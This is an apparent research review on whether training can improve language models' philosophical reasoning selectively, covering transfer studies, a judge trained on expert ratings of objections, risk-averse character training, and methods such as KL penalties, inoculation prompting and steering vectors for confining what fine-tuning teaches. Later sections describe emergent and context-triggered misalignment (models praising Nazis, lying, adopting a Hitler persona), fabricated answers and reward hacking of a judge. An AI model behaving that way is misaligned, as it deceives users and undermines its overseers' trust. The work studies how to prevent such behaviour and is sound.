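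Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found much less transfer in *Breaking Barriers*. They first compared 18 existing models with their versions before reinforcement learning. The models had gained 2.9 points on average in the subjects they trained on and lost 3.2 points in other subjects. Models trained on mathematics, programming or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in programming, but lost 0.3 on "knowledge-intensive" tasks, such as legal, medical and financial questions, which require more interpretation and judgement.

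Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a small Qwen-based model, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. Training on mathematics also improved programming but significantly lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tasks. Training on programming also lowered those scores. The gap between the trained subject and the others widened as training continued, then levelled off. But the same training on mathematics raised a Llama model's scores by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere.

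The two studies may disagree because they started from different models. Huan's model had not yet learned to answer questions properly, so almost any training could help it. The small model that Hu and colleagues trained had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions and had less room for such gains. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports results closer to Hu's. Training Qwen2.5 models on mathematics helped with other mathematics but not readily with programming, science or logic, and the 14-billion-weight models got worse at zebra puzzles.

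Of these tests, the legal questions come closest to testing argument, but the evidence from them is weak. After training on finance, a Llama model fell from 6.4 to 4.8 per cent on LegalBench and from 3.3 to 1.3 per cent on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. PubMedQA's answers are yes, no or maybe, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. Scores this low must reflect answers in the wrong form, so a change of two points does not measure judgement.

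Neither Huan nor Hu asked models to assess an objection or write their own argument. On LMCA, longer reasoning brought no average gain, and that result is still better evidence that training on verifiable tasks carries over poorly to conceptual questions.

Transfer in the other direction, from looser reasoning to mathematics, matters more for whether philosophical reasoning can be improved selectively. Hu and colleagues found that training on knowledge-intensive subjects improved mathematics and left programming about the same. They suggest that looser kinds of reasoning include the stricter kinds. If that were true of philosophy, training on philosophical arguments would improve mathematics, even though training on mathematics doesn't improve philosophical argument. But their model got worse at the knowledge-intensive tasks it was being trained to do, so its gains in mathematics probably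 didn't come from better judgement about law or medicine.

### New ability or existing ability

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches models anything. On one view, it only makes them more reliable at what they could already do, which would make it a powerful form of elicitation. The usual evidence compares a model's success in one attempt with its success in many. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is:

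**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

Suppose, to use invented numbers, a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and a harder one 5 per cent. After RLVR, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 17.5 to 45 per cent. With 64 attempts at each problem, however, the original model would almost certainly solve the first and have a 96 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model could solve only the first.

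Some real models behave like this. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research*, a post on the blog Inspecting Intelligence, summarises the dispute over whether RLVR extends what a model can solve. RLVR-trained models solve more problems than their predecessors when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. Other groups report that longer and better-regulated training extends what a model can solve.

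*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a clear example of elicitation. The researchers trained a version of OLMo-2 with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem, and assigned rewards at random. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5 to as much as 68.5 per cent. The training included no problems and no information about correct answers, so it must have brought out ability the model already had. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen. The result was very different when the researchers left out the instruction.

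In the arithmetic experiment by Wu and colleagues, however, training with correct rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B beyond its earlier limits: it outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. They think it learned to combine single steps of arithmetic it could already do into long calculations. Llama 3.1 8B did not pass this mark, even with correct rewards. The puzzle-trained model's gain on OlymMATH-Hard also counts against a pure elicitation view, because it appeared with 32 attempts per problem.

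Both sides could be right about different cases. A short training run on a model with much unused ability will mostly draw out that ability, while a long run on tasks that require new combinations of skills may add new ability.

Whether training creates new ability or only brings out existing ability affects how to interpret an experiment on philosophy. Suppose a team trains a model on philosophical arguments and its programming also improves. If the training only brought out existing programming ability, a company that had trained the model for programming would probably have brought it out anyway, so the team's work would add little to what that company's best models can do. If the training created new ability, the spillover would be a real advance, and critics of selective improvement would have more reason to worry.

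A model with a lot of unused ability may improve at everything after almost any training, which would make philosophical reasoning look less separable from general conceptual reasoning than it is. Starting from a thoroughly trained model would reduce this problem, as would a control run that trains on the same arguments with shuffled ratings. Any broad gain that also appeared in the control run could not have come from learning to judge arguments.

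Generating many answers to the same question is also less useful in philosophy than in mathematics. A program can pick out the one correct solution among 32, but someone would have to read 32 essays on free will to find the best, and two philosophers might choose different ones. Training a model to give a good answer on its first attempt is therefore more useful in philosophy, even if it adds no new ability.

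### Whether RLVR damages philosophical ability

Training on verifiable tasks may do little for philosophy, and it might even do harm. The post on Inspecting Intelligence proposes that the best model for conceptual work may be an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before training was complete. The proposal builds partly on a worry raised by Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, that AI abilities are skewed towards short, easily verified tasks. The post suggests that training on such tasks makes a model produce a narrower range of ideas, stop admitting uncertainty, and write worse in ways that are hard to notice.

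There is some evidence of narrowing. A model's outputs become less varied during training, and results from giving models many attempts at mathematics and coding problems are consistent with this. But the usual measures count words and phrases, so they can't show whether a model has fewer ideas or expresses the same ideas in fewer ways. Some of the lost variety also consists of bad answers, and losing those is an improvement. Researchers had already described the narrowing in 2022, before RLVR became common, in models trained on human preferences.

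OpenAI's o3 invented answers to 33 per cent of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16 per cent for the earlier o1. A likely cause is that many rewards give nothing for "I don't know", so a guess can only raise the score. The rules in *Logic-RL* encourage guessing even more, because they deduct 2 points for a missing answer but only 1.5 for a wrong one.

Rewards needn't work this way, however. Sun and Meel gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and slightly less than −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average from answering only if:

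**p − (1 − p)(1 + ε) > 0**

Here *ε* is the small extra penalty, so answering raises the expected reward only when the model is at least slightly more likely to be right than wrong. This kind of overconfidence comes from a particular choice of reward, which developers can change without giving up RLVR.

Applying these findings to philosophy is conjecture. A model that invents a birthday gives a wrong answer to a question that has a right one. A philosopher would be more concerned about a model that gives a settled answer to an unsettled question, such as which moral theory is correct, or that accepts a false premise in the question. The post cites no measurement of whether RLVR makes either behavior more common, and no comparison of checkpoints on open-ended work.

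The transfer experiments give the hypothesis limited support. Training on mathematics lowered scores on knowledge-intensive tasks in Hu's study, but problems with the form of the answers may explain some of the drop. In Huan's study, RLVR did not harm performance on any test, whereas supervised fine-tuning on written solutions lowered the instruction-following score from 69 to 42 per cent. If a model's philosophy does get worse during training on mathematics, supervised fine-tuning may contribute more than reinforcement learning. An "earlier checkpoint" might then not be early enough, because developers often fine-tune models on other models' reasoning before any reinforcement learning begins.

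RLVR may also make a model better at some parts of philosophy than an earlier checkpoint would be. Conceptual research requires keeping track of a long argument and checking its steps, and training on verifiable tasks improves both. Asking for several candidate answers, or taking many samples and choosing among them, recovers some of the lost variety. Another option, suggested in the post, is to use one model to generate ideas and a more heavily trained one to criticize them.

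A weaker version of the hypothesis would be enough for selective gains. Suppose RLVR greatly improves a model's programming but doesn't change how well it judges arguments. The earlier checkpoint would then be as good at philosophy as the finished model, and better relative to its general capability. Somebody who wanted philosophical help without strong programming ability might prefer it. Conceptual reasoning scores have risen from one generation of models to the next, but this does not refute the weaker version, since companies change much more than the amount of RLVR between generations.

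A first test could compare the pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same open-weight model. The post proposes that philosophers grade each model's reasoning as well as its verdict, checking whether the reasoning identifies a trap in the question, considers alternatives and tracks uncertainty. They would need to grade the best of many attempts as well as the first, because a model that has only become less varied might still produce the same good idea on the tenth try.

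## Experiments that train on philosophical judgement

Philosophical arguments have no answer key, so training a model on them requires some other signal. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses expert ratings of the objections in LMCA, which cover ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The experiment comes close to what supporters of selective improvement have in mind, because it trains a model almost entirely on judgements about philosophy.

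### Turning a rating into a training signal

The team wanted Qwen 3.6-27B to give each objection the rating an expert would give it. The prompt presents a position and an objection, explains the rating scheme and asks for one digit from 0 to 9. Before a language model writes anything, it calculates a score for every token that could come next. The researchers took the scores of the ten digits, *z*₀ to *z*₉, and converted them into probabilities:

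**p(d) = e^(z_d) / (e^(z₀) + e^(z₁) + … + e^(z₉))**

The model's rating is the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 60 per cent to 7 and 40 per cent to 8, the rating is 7.4. The same prompt always produces the same rating, whereas ratings given after a written chain of thought vary from one attempt to the next.

Training the average to match the expert's rating would be simple, but it has a flaw. For an objection that the expert rated 0.5, the model could put half its probability on 0 and half on 9. The average would be right, although the model would in effect be calling the objection either worthless or perfect. The team instead trained the probabilities to form a bell curve around the expert's rating. If *r* is that rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *σ* is the width of the curve, a target of this kind is:

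**q(d) ∝ e^(−(d − 9r)² / 2σ²)**

The ten values are scaled to add up to 1. Training then reduces the cross-entropy between the target and the model's probabilities:

**loss = −Σ q(d) × ln p(d)**

A rating close to the expert's costs the model little, which makes sense because the expert could easily have chosen a slightly different number.

One example is the weak objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, which Cooper rated 0. The table uses an assumed width of 1 and invented probabilities for the model.

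| Digit | Target | Model before training | Model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.346 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.077 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 5 to 9 together | 0.000 | 0.90 | 0.04 |

Before training, practically all of the target lies on digits to which the model gives a probability of 0.02, so the loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. After training it is:

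**0.570 × 0.69 + 0.346 × 1.20 + 0.077 × 2.30 + 0.006 × 3.00 ≈ 1.01**

The loss can't fall below 0.92 in this example, because the target itself is spread over several digits.

The researchers trained a rank-16 adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix. For a 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix, the thin matrices would be 5,000 by 16 and 16 by 5,000. Together they would contain 160,000 new numbers, compared with 25 million in the original matrix.

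They divided the data into training and test objections in five ways and trained an adapter on each split for three epochs, or passes through the training set. One training set contained 343 objections. According to Cooper and colleagues, rating an objection to a short position takes 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, an expert would need about 57 hours to rate 343 objections, so a company could copy the method cheaply for another kind of judgement.

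### Results on unseen objections

Training reduced the ranking error on all five test sets. It closed about half the gap between the original Qwen and Claude Opus 4.8, and the trained model often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models had the advantage of writing out their reasoning, and the team averaged three attempts from each, while Qwen rated each objection in a single pass.

Three epochs were too few, so the team trained again on the fourth split for twelve epochs. This run used 262 objections instead of 343 because the team set some aside for validation.

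| Test on the fourth split | Original model | 3 epochs | 12 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin translation | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

Qwen's English error fell by 31 per cent after three epochs and 52 per cent after twelve, though the twelve-epoch result comes from a single split. The error after twelve epochs looks close to the 0.0501 that Opus 4.8 achieved with written reasoning in the team's preliminary test, but that was a separate evaluation, so the comparison doesn't show that Qwen had caught up.

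The model's fit to its training ratings rose from 0.20 to 0.98 by the twelfth epoch. When Cooper and her colleagues tested their own consistency, her initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.123, and her double-checked ratings by 0.077. A model that fits her ratings this closely must therefore have memorised some of her mistakes. Memorisation often makes a model worse on new examples, but the error on unseen objections kept falling, so the model had also learned something that applied to them.

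### Discernment, style and one rater's standards

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad objections. One test set contained 100 objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 written by models and 42 by people. The original Qwen rated the model-written objections 0.72 on average and the human-written ones 0.62. It rated 29 per cent of the model-written objections and 10 per cent of the human-written ones at least 0.9. The trained model rated none of the 100 that high.

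These high ratings disappeared partly because the training target discourages extreme ratings for any objection. If the bell curve had a width of 2, even an objection the expert rated 1 would have a target average of only about 0.86. The lower ranking error is better evidence, because a model can't reduce it by lowering all its ratings.

The original Qwen may have been mistaking fluent, confident prose for good argument. If so, training could have helped just by teaching it to ignore fluency, which would be useful but would hardly count as better philosophical reasoning. The researchers also point out that judge models helped select the model-written objections, so the dataset contains a disproportionate number of bad objections that models tend to overrate.

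The team tested whether Qwen relied on style by having the trained model rate rewritten versions of the objections, and the improvement remained. This rules out the possibility that Qwen had memorised the wording of its training examples. It is weaker evidence about style in general, because Qwen's ratings hardly changed with the wording even before training. Either its leniency never depended much on wording, or the rewrites kept whatever features had made it lenient.

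The Mandarin translations changed the text more. After three epochs, the trained model did worse than the original model on the translations in two of the five splits. After twelve epochs on the fourth split, the trained model did nearly as well in Mandarin as in English. An adapter that had learned only to penalize certain English phrases would not produce that result.

Some shortcuts also work on translated text. For instance, long objections by the researchers are almost always strong, and a translation of a long text is usually long. The model may also have learned that some kinds of objection are usually weak, such as the complaint that the author ignores cultural differences. That would be partly a shortcut and partly real knowledge about arguments. A harder test would only pair objections that have the same source and similar length.

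The method may also explain why the gains are concentrated on weak objections. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *JudgeLRM* that supervised fine-tuning improves judges less on tasks where more of the examples require reasoning. Dismissing an irrelevant objection often takes one step, while deciding which of two good objections does more damage can take many. A judge that answers in a single pass has little room for those steps, although Qwen's twelve-epoch result suggests that three epochs had not reached the limit.

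Alternatively, the model may have learned the standards of Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the objections. Her ratings are not idiosyncratic, since two colleagues' ratings were closer to hers than those of GPT-5, the best model at the time. Alexander Kastner's ratings differed from hers by an average of 0.159, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5 on the same objections. For Chi Nguyen, the figures were 0.151 and 0.211. But the three work together and discuss how to rate, so their agreement doesn't show that other philosophers would agree with them.

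Some ratings require choices on which reasonable experts differ. One position in the dataset holds that selecting for a deaf child in IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The objection to this position appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. Many people initially find such views attractive, but philosophers have raised serious problems for them. A rater has to decide how much weight to give these problems when assessing the objection, and the raters did not always agree. A model trained on one person's ratings will tend to learn to weigh such problems as she does.

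Some objections simply reject a disputed view, such as the view that one should take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem, so the rater has to take a side. Cooper's team has argued against training AI systems towards causal decision theory, and a judge trained on the team's ratings might reflect its conclusions as well as its standards of argument. Researchers could check this by comparing the judge's ratings with those of outside philosophers, including some who favour taking both boxes.

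### Effects beyond the dataset

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports no tests of mathematics, programming or general knowledge. It also does not give the trained model's results on ACCoRD, DTBench or any argument dataset other than LMCA. Without these results, nobody can calculate the selective gain directly.

Across the 28 models in the 2025 comparison, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index was associated with a ranking error about 0.0028 lower. On the fourth split, three epochs of training reduced Qwen's error by 0.035. For general improvement to explain this, Qwen would have had to gain about 12 points on the index, or roughly ten months of progress at the frontier. Training on a few hundred ratings is very unlikely to have done that. The comparison is rough, because the 28 models wrote out their reasoning and Qwen did not, but most of Qwen's improvement probably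 didn't come from greater general capability.

This estimate doesn't show that Qwen improved at philosophical reasoning, because it would be the same if Qwen had learned only Cooper's preferences or the typical faults of model-written objections. It also doesn't show whether the gain extended to conceptual reasoning outside philosophy. The post gives no results by subject, but the team could check this with its existing data by training on objections in ethics and philosophy of mind, then testing on politics and AI strategy.

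The training could improve or harm the model's other abilities. It adjusted the probabilities of ten digits after one kind of prompt, so it gave the model no practice at writing programs or essays. But the adapter also affects everything else the model writes.

Training on philosophical judgement is perhaps most likely to spill over into judging other kinds of text. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues treat judging as a general capability and criticise earlier training methods for focusing only on the judging task. They train judges the way developers train general models, with supervised fine-tuning followed by training on pairs of better and worse responses. If judging is one skill, a model that learns to reject bad objections to utilitarianism should also get better at rejecting bad summaries and bad business plans. That would be a broad gain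 in conceptual reasoning, useful to any company that uses models as judges.

In a plan on Manifund, Nguyen's team has also proposed two experiments on how training spreads within decision theory. In one, researchers would change a model's stated opinions about decision theory and see whether its choices in particular problems changed too. In the other, they would train models on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, played against copies of themselves, and then ask for their opinions. The team expects this training to produce behaviour that fits causal decision theory. Both experiments concern attitudes, so they could show that training spreads from one part of decision theory to another without showing that a model had become better at decision theory.

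### Training a character and testing its judgement

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained models to be cautious with their own resources, so that a misaligned agent might accept a modest payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a takeover. They used LMCA only to look for side effects of this training.

They described the intended character in a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am content with enough". The list also specified a utility function for gains of *x* dollars:

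**u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)**

An agent with this function values a coin flip between $100 and nothing at about $38, so it would rather have a certain $40. It still takes some risks, though, and prefers a 75 per cent chance of $600 to a certain $5.

Training used two copies of the same model, the first with the constitution in its prompt and the second without it. For each token the second copy wrote, the researchers compared the probabilities the two copies gave that token. They then trained the second copy towards what the first would have written. The 960 questions were about ordinary decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one. None required the model to judge a philosophical argument.

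The team repeated this with twelve versions of the constitution on two Qwen models and two models from Gemma, Google's family of open models. It also trained three control characters: one who was neutral about risk, one who sought it out, and an unrelated one who looks after a small-town mineral collection.

The training worked well on the Gemma models. The best version of Gemma-4-31B chose the cautious option in about 90 per cent of the main test questions, up from 14 per cent. The table shows the effect on LMCA, with error measured as the average distance from the expert's ratings rather than as a ranking error. Lower is better.

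| Model | Before training, with 95% interval | Twelve risk-averse versions | Their average | Mineral collector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.355 (0.339 to 0.372) | 0.341 to 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.378 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.318 (0.301 to 0.335) | 0.310 to 0.324 | 0.314 | 0.347 |

All 24 risk-averse models scored within the original models' intervals on judging arguments. Most scored slightly higher than before, but so did most of the models with neutral or risk-seeking characters, so caution was not the cause. Scores on a general knowledge exam hardly changed either. A large change in a model's preferences therefore had little effect on how well it judged arguments.

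The Gemma models each wrote more than 20 million tokens while learning to be cautious, and their ratings barely improved. If almost any fine-tuning raised LMCA scores, their scores should have risen more. Qwen's improvement therefore probably came from training on the expert ratings. But the Gemma models never practised giving ratings, so some of Qwen's improvement could have come from that practice. Training Qwen on shuffled ratings would show how much.

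The mineral collector did worse on LMCA in both models, while its score on the knowledge exam changed by one percentage point. Training may have harmed its judgement but not its general knowledge, or the collector may have reasoned less before giving its ratings. Its answers were short. In Gemma-4-31B it wrote 17 million tokens during training, compared with 24 to 27 million for the cautious characters. The LMCA prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas the exam required only a letter, so short answers could have lowered the LMCA score without affecting the exam score.

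Other dispositions did change. The cautious versions of Qwen3.8-27B preferred a smaller immediate reward to a larger later one in about 72 per cent of questions, up from 33. On DTBench, the cautious versions of Qwen3.5-9B agreed with evidential decision theory 53 per cent of the time on average, down from 63. Dhoot and colleagues suggest that a shift away from evidential reasoning suits a cautious agent, but the risk-seeking character reduced agreement further, to 47 per cent. Their tables cover DTBench's attitude questions but not accuracy on its capability questions, so we can't tell from these shifts whether the models became better or worse at decision theory.

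The LMCA results also aren't comparable with Cooper's, because the researchers wrote their own rating prompt. Qwen3.8-27B often ran out of space before it finished its reasoning, and they left the Qwen models out of the main LMCA results. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models used extended thinking on this test. The comparison between versions of the same Gemma model is more reliable, since they all received the same prompt.

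### Judging arguments and writing them

A model that judges objections perfectly might still write poor ones. The trained Qwen model only has to output a digit to score an objection that somebody else thought of. To write a good objection, it would have to find a weakness that nobody had pointed out to it.

Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap in the Counterexample Game. Its judgements agreed with people's about as well as people's judgements agreed with each other, but people rejected about two-thirds of the counterexamples it wrote.

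Cooper and colleagues report that a model writing objections occasionally makes a correct point "by accident", then adds an example that shows it has not understood the point. Raters disagreed about how much credit such an objection deserves. A generous judge may read the missing understanding into the objection, and training on that judge's scores would then reward the model whether or not it understood the point.

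A judge can still help a weak writer by picking the best of the many objections the writer produces. Suppose that 5 per cent of the writer's objections are good, and that the judge accepts every good one but also 10 per cent of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 objections, it accepts 50 good ones and 95 bad ones. This raises the share of good objections from 5 per cent to about a third, but a person would still have to read all 145 to find the good ones. Selection also can't produce a kind of idea that the writer never has.

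The researchers next propose training a model to write objections that the judge rates highly. They expect reward hacking to be a major problem, because the writer would find ways to score well without arguing well. When the judge selects from a fixed set of objections, it encounters only the mistakes that the writer happens to make, whereas training makes the writer better at producing whatever the judge accepts, including bad objections. The judge would also have to rate kinds of objections that don't appear in LMCA, and its test results don't guarantee that it would rate those accurately.

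Having the judge give reasons might help. In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues observe that most reward models, which supply the scores used in training, produce only a number. They train a reward model to write critiques as well, on the hypothesis that this improves its scores. A philosophical judge trained this way would have to state what is wrong with an objection, and experts could check whether its reasons were sound. It would also be practising argument, so its skill at judging might begin to carry over to writing.

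In her update on Manifund, Nguyen describes the team's goal as an LLM critic that would write high-quality objections to any argument. She says the team thought it was close to having a model that could write good comments on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI and philosophy. The update includes no measurements. A proper test would have philosophers grade objections the model wrote before and after training, without knowing which were which.

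The same test should include programming and other unrelated skills, because learning to write arguments could have wider effects than learning to rate them. The Qwen judge learned to answer one kind of prompt with a single digit. A model trained to write arguments would practise planning them, anticipating replies and checking that each step follows, over thousands of words. Those skills are useful well beyond philosophy, so this model might improve much more broadly, even if further tests showed that the judge's gain was highly selective.

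## Experiments that try to confine what training teaches

If learning to write arguments also made a model better at planning and checking its work, a team that wanted only the philosophical gain would need a way to prevent the other improvements. Researchers have developed several methods for limiting what a model learns, mostly to stop bad behaviour or dangerous knowledge from spreading. They have tested these methods mainly on dispositions, such as a willingness to deceive, and on bodies of knowledge, such as virology. Philosophical reasoning is a skill, and the same methods may not confine it. A model can be ignorant of viruses without reasoning any worse about other things, but a reasoning skill is harder to separate from the model's other abilities.

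### Narrow training with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley's team discovered this in a 2025 experiment, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned a model to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained only code.

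Betley's team also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models did not become misaligned on the standard test questions. The team suggested that this was because the code no longer implied a malicious assistant. If so, the trait that spread from the original data was the malice implied by the code.

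Many other kinds of data have a similar effect. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful security advice (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). Its rate of misaligned answers to general questions rose from less than 0.1 per cent to 26 per cent. Insecure code raised the rate to only 4 per cent in this small model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues even found some misalignment in models that had learned unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025).

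The original models could presumably already write cruel answers, and training made them more likely to do so. Philosophical training might spread similarly if it changed a disposition. A model trained to reject weak objections could start judging everything more strictly, including essays and programs, without gaining any new ability. Emergent misalignment provides much less evidence about how far improvement would spread if a model learned to find flaws that it couldn't find before.

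### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Training Betley's model to write insecure code made it misaligned in general, not only when writing code. Soligo and colleagues (2026), whose work Kaczér and colleagues summarise, explain that this happened because becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one domain, and the result is more stable.

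A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how a general change can be the smaller one. Suppose a model is learning to give reckless financial advice. It can become more reckless in general, by an amount *g*, or more reckless about money alone, by an amount *n*. Pretraining has already given it a well-developed notion of recklessness, so a general change has three times the effect of a specific one. To fit the training examples, the changes must satisfy:

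**3g + n = 1**

If training favours small changes, as measured by *g*² + *n*², it will end near *g* = 0.3 and *n* = 0.1. Recklessness outside finance then rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, almost as much as within it. A purely narrow solution, with *g* = 0 and *n* = 1, would need a change about three times as large.

The result depends on how effective the general change is. If a general change were half as effective as a specific one, the smallest solution would be *g* = 0.4 and *n* = 0.8, and only a fifth of the gain would spread. Pretraining data contains many malicious and reckless characters, so general changes are probably unusually effective at producing emergent misalignment. It is not known whether they are also unusually effective at producing careful reasoning.

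Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice under several schedules, including some that repeatedly lowered and then raised the rate. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data as well as the others but was meaningfully less misaligned elsewhere. The runs may all have reached the same solution, so a narrow one could still exist.

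### Penalising changes in behaviour

A more direct approach is to penalise the model for changing its behaviour outside the target domain:

**total loss = loss on target examples + λ × average KL on prompts from other domains**

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compares the new model's probability *p* for each possible next token *x* with the original model's probability *p*₀:

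**KL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / p₀(x))**

If the original model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the new model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.51.

Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo's team suppressed emergent misalignment with a KL penalty, but that the misalignment spread after a little more training without the penalty. In their own experiments, Kaczér's team calculated the penalty on the training examples, so it also discouraged the model from learning the target behaviour. The table compares this penalty with three other defences. The last column comes from separate training on arithmetic with swapped symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication. All figures are percentages from single runs.

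| Training method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers about security | Correct answers in altered arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.3 | 16.8 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Persona-vector steering | 1.8 | 6.2 | 34.9 |
| Inoculation prompting | 17.9 | 14.7 | 34.6 |
| Selected benign examples | 1.3 | 18.2 | 36.1 |

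An ideal defence would have a low figure in the first column and high figures in the other two. Mixing in selected benign examples came closest, and adding 5 per cent of such data was enough. The researchers chose the examples by comparing an aligned model with several deliberately misaligned ones and picking answers to which the misaligned models assigned a much lower probability.

The altered arithmetic is a skill, and the KL penalty stopped the model from learning it. A penalty calculated on other subjects might not have this effect. The experiment tested whether the model could learn the arithmetic, not whether learning it changed how the model reasoned elsewhere.

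Ordinary tests can also make mixing in harmless data look more effective than it is. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 per cent insecure code and 10 per cent helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions, but to 25 per cent when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

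They call this conditional misalignment. Training had limited the trait to certain contexts, but in those contexts the model's behavior was still worse than anything in its training data. They diluted the bad data with ordinary conversation and recipes, so it is unclear whether the benign examples that Kaczér and colleagues selected would work better.

### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts so that the model has less reason to change in general:

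1. Identify the unwanted trait that the data might teach.
2. Add an instruction to the training examples that asks for this trait.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often wrote in capitals. Telling a model that it was a malicious assistant while training it on insecure code nearly eliminated emergent misalignment, but the model still learned to write insecure code.

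They think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish with probability 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. The instruction then reduces the loss from the choice of language from −ln 0.01 = 4.61 to −ln 0.95 = 0.05, which leaves little for training to correct.

The instruction can then become a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included answers matching Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. Without inoculation, models claimed to be Hitler 31 per cent of the time when questions used the training format. They inoculated ten models with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, and seven of these made the claim at most 1 per cent of the time. When the instruction was present, the rate was nearly 100 per cent. Telling a model never to adopt unexpected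 characters also often triggered the persona.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaces the ordinary description of the trait with an invented word, but this variant has the same weakness. Mentioning a quarantine environment in the system prompt raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51 on one set of questions and from 0.17 to 0.37 on another. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to narrow the trigger by also training with prompts that don't ask for the trait, including negations of the inoculation prompt. Across six set-ups, leaving out the negations increased average leakage to other prompts.

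These results concern dispositions and habits such as answering in Spanish. A new skill would probably be harder to inoculate against, because the model apparently has to be able to show the trait on request. Tan and colleagues found that inoculation prompts relying on an invented association worked only if the model had already learned the association. An instruction to judge every kind of argument well could therefore bring out only the judgement that a model already has. Where the instruction did work, it might also make expert ratings of philosophical objections so unsurprising that the model learned little from them.

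### Removing or adding a concept during training

Other methods intervene on a model's activations, the numbers that it calculates between reading a prompt and producing an output. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts by finding a direction *v* in the activations that corresponds to an unwanted concept. During training, it removes the part of each activation *h* that lies in this direction:

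**h′ = h − (h · v)v**

Here *v* has a length of 1. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Training then can't reduce the loss by strengthening the concept, so it has to fit the examples in some other way. The developer stops removing the direction after training.

Persona-vector steering adds the unwanted concept instead of removing it. Kaczér and colleagues had a model answer the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, then took the average difference in activations as a vector *e*. During training they added a multiple of it:

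**h′ = h + αe**

The vector already supplies the malice, so training doesn't need to build it into the weights. On insecure code, this method reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0 to 0.1 per cent, and the model still wrote bad code about as often as before. On security advice, it also kept the model from learning much of the narrow behaviour, as the table shows.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent, but accuracy fell to 38 per cent when training used the steering vector at the strength used in the main experiments. The vector probably spoiled the attempts the model was supposed to learn from. Steering had thus confined a disposition but unintentionally interfered with a reasoning skill.

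### Directing learning to part of the network

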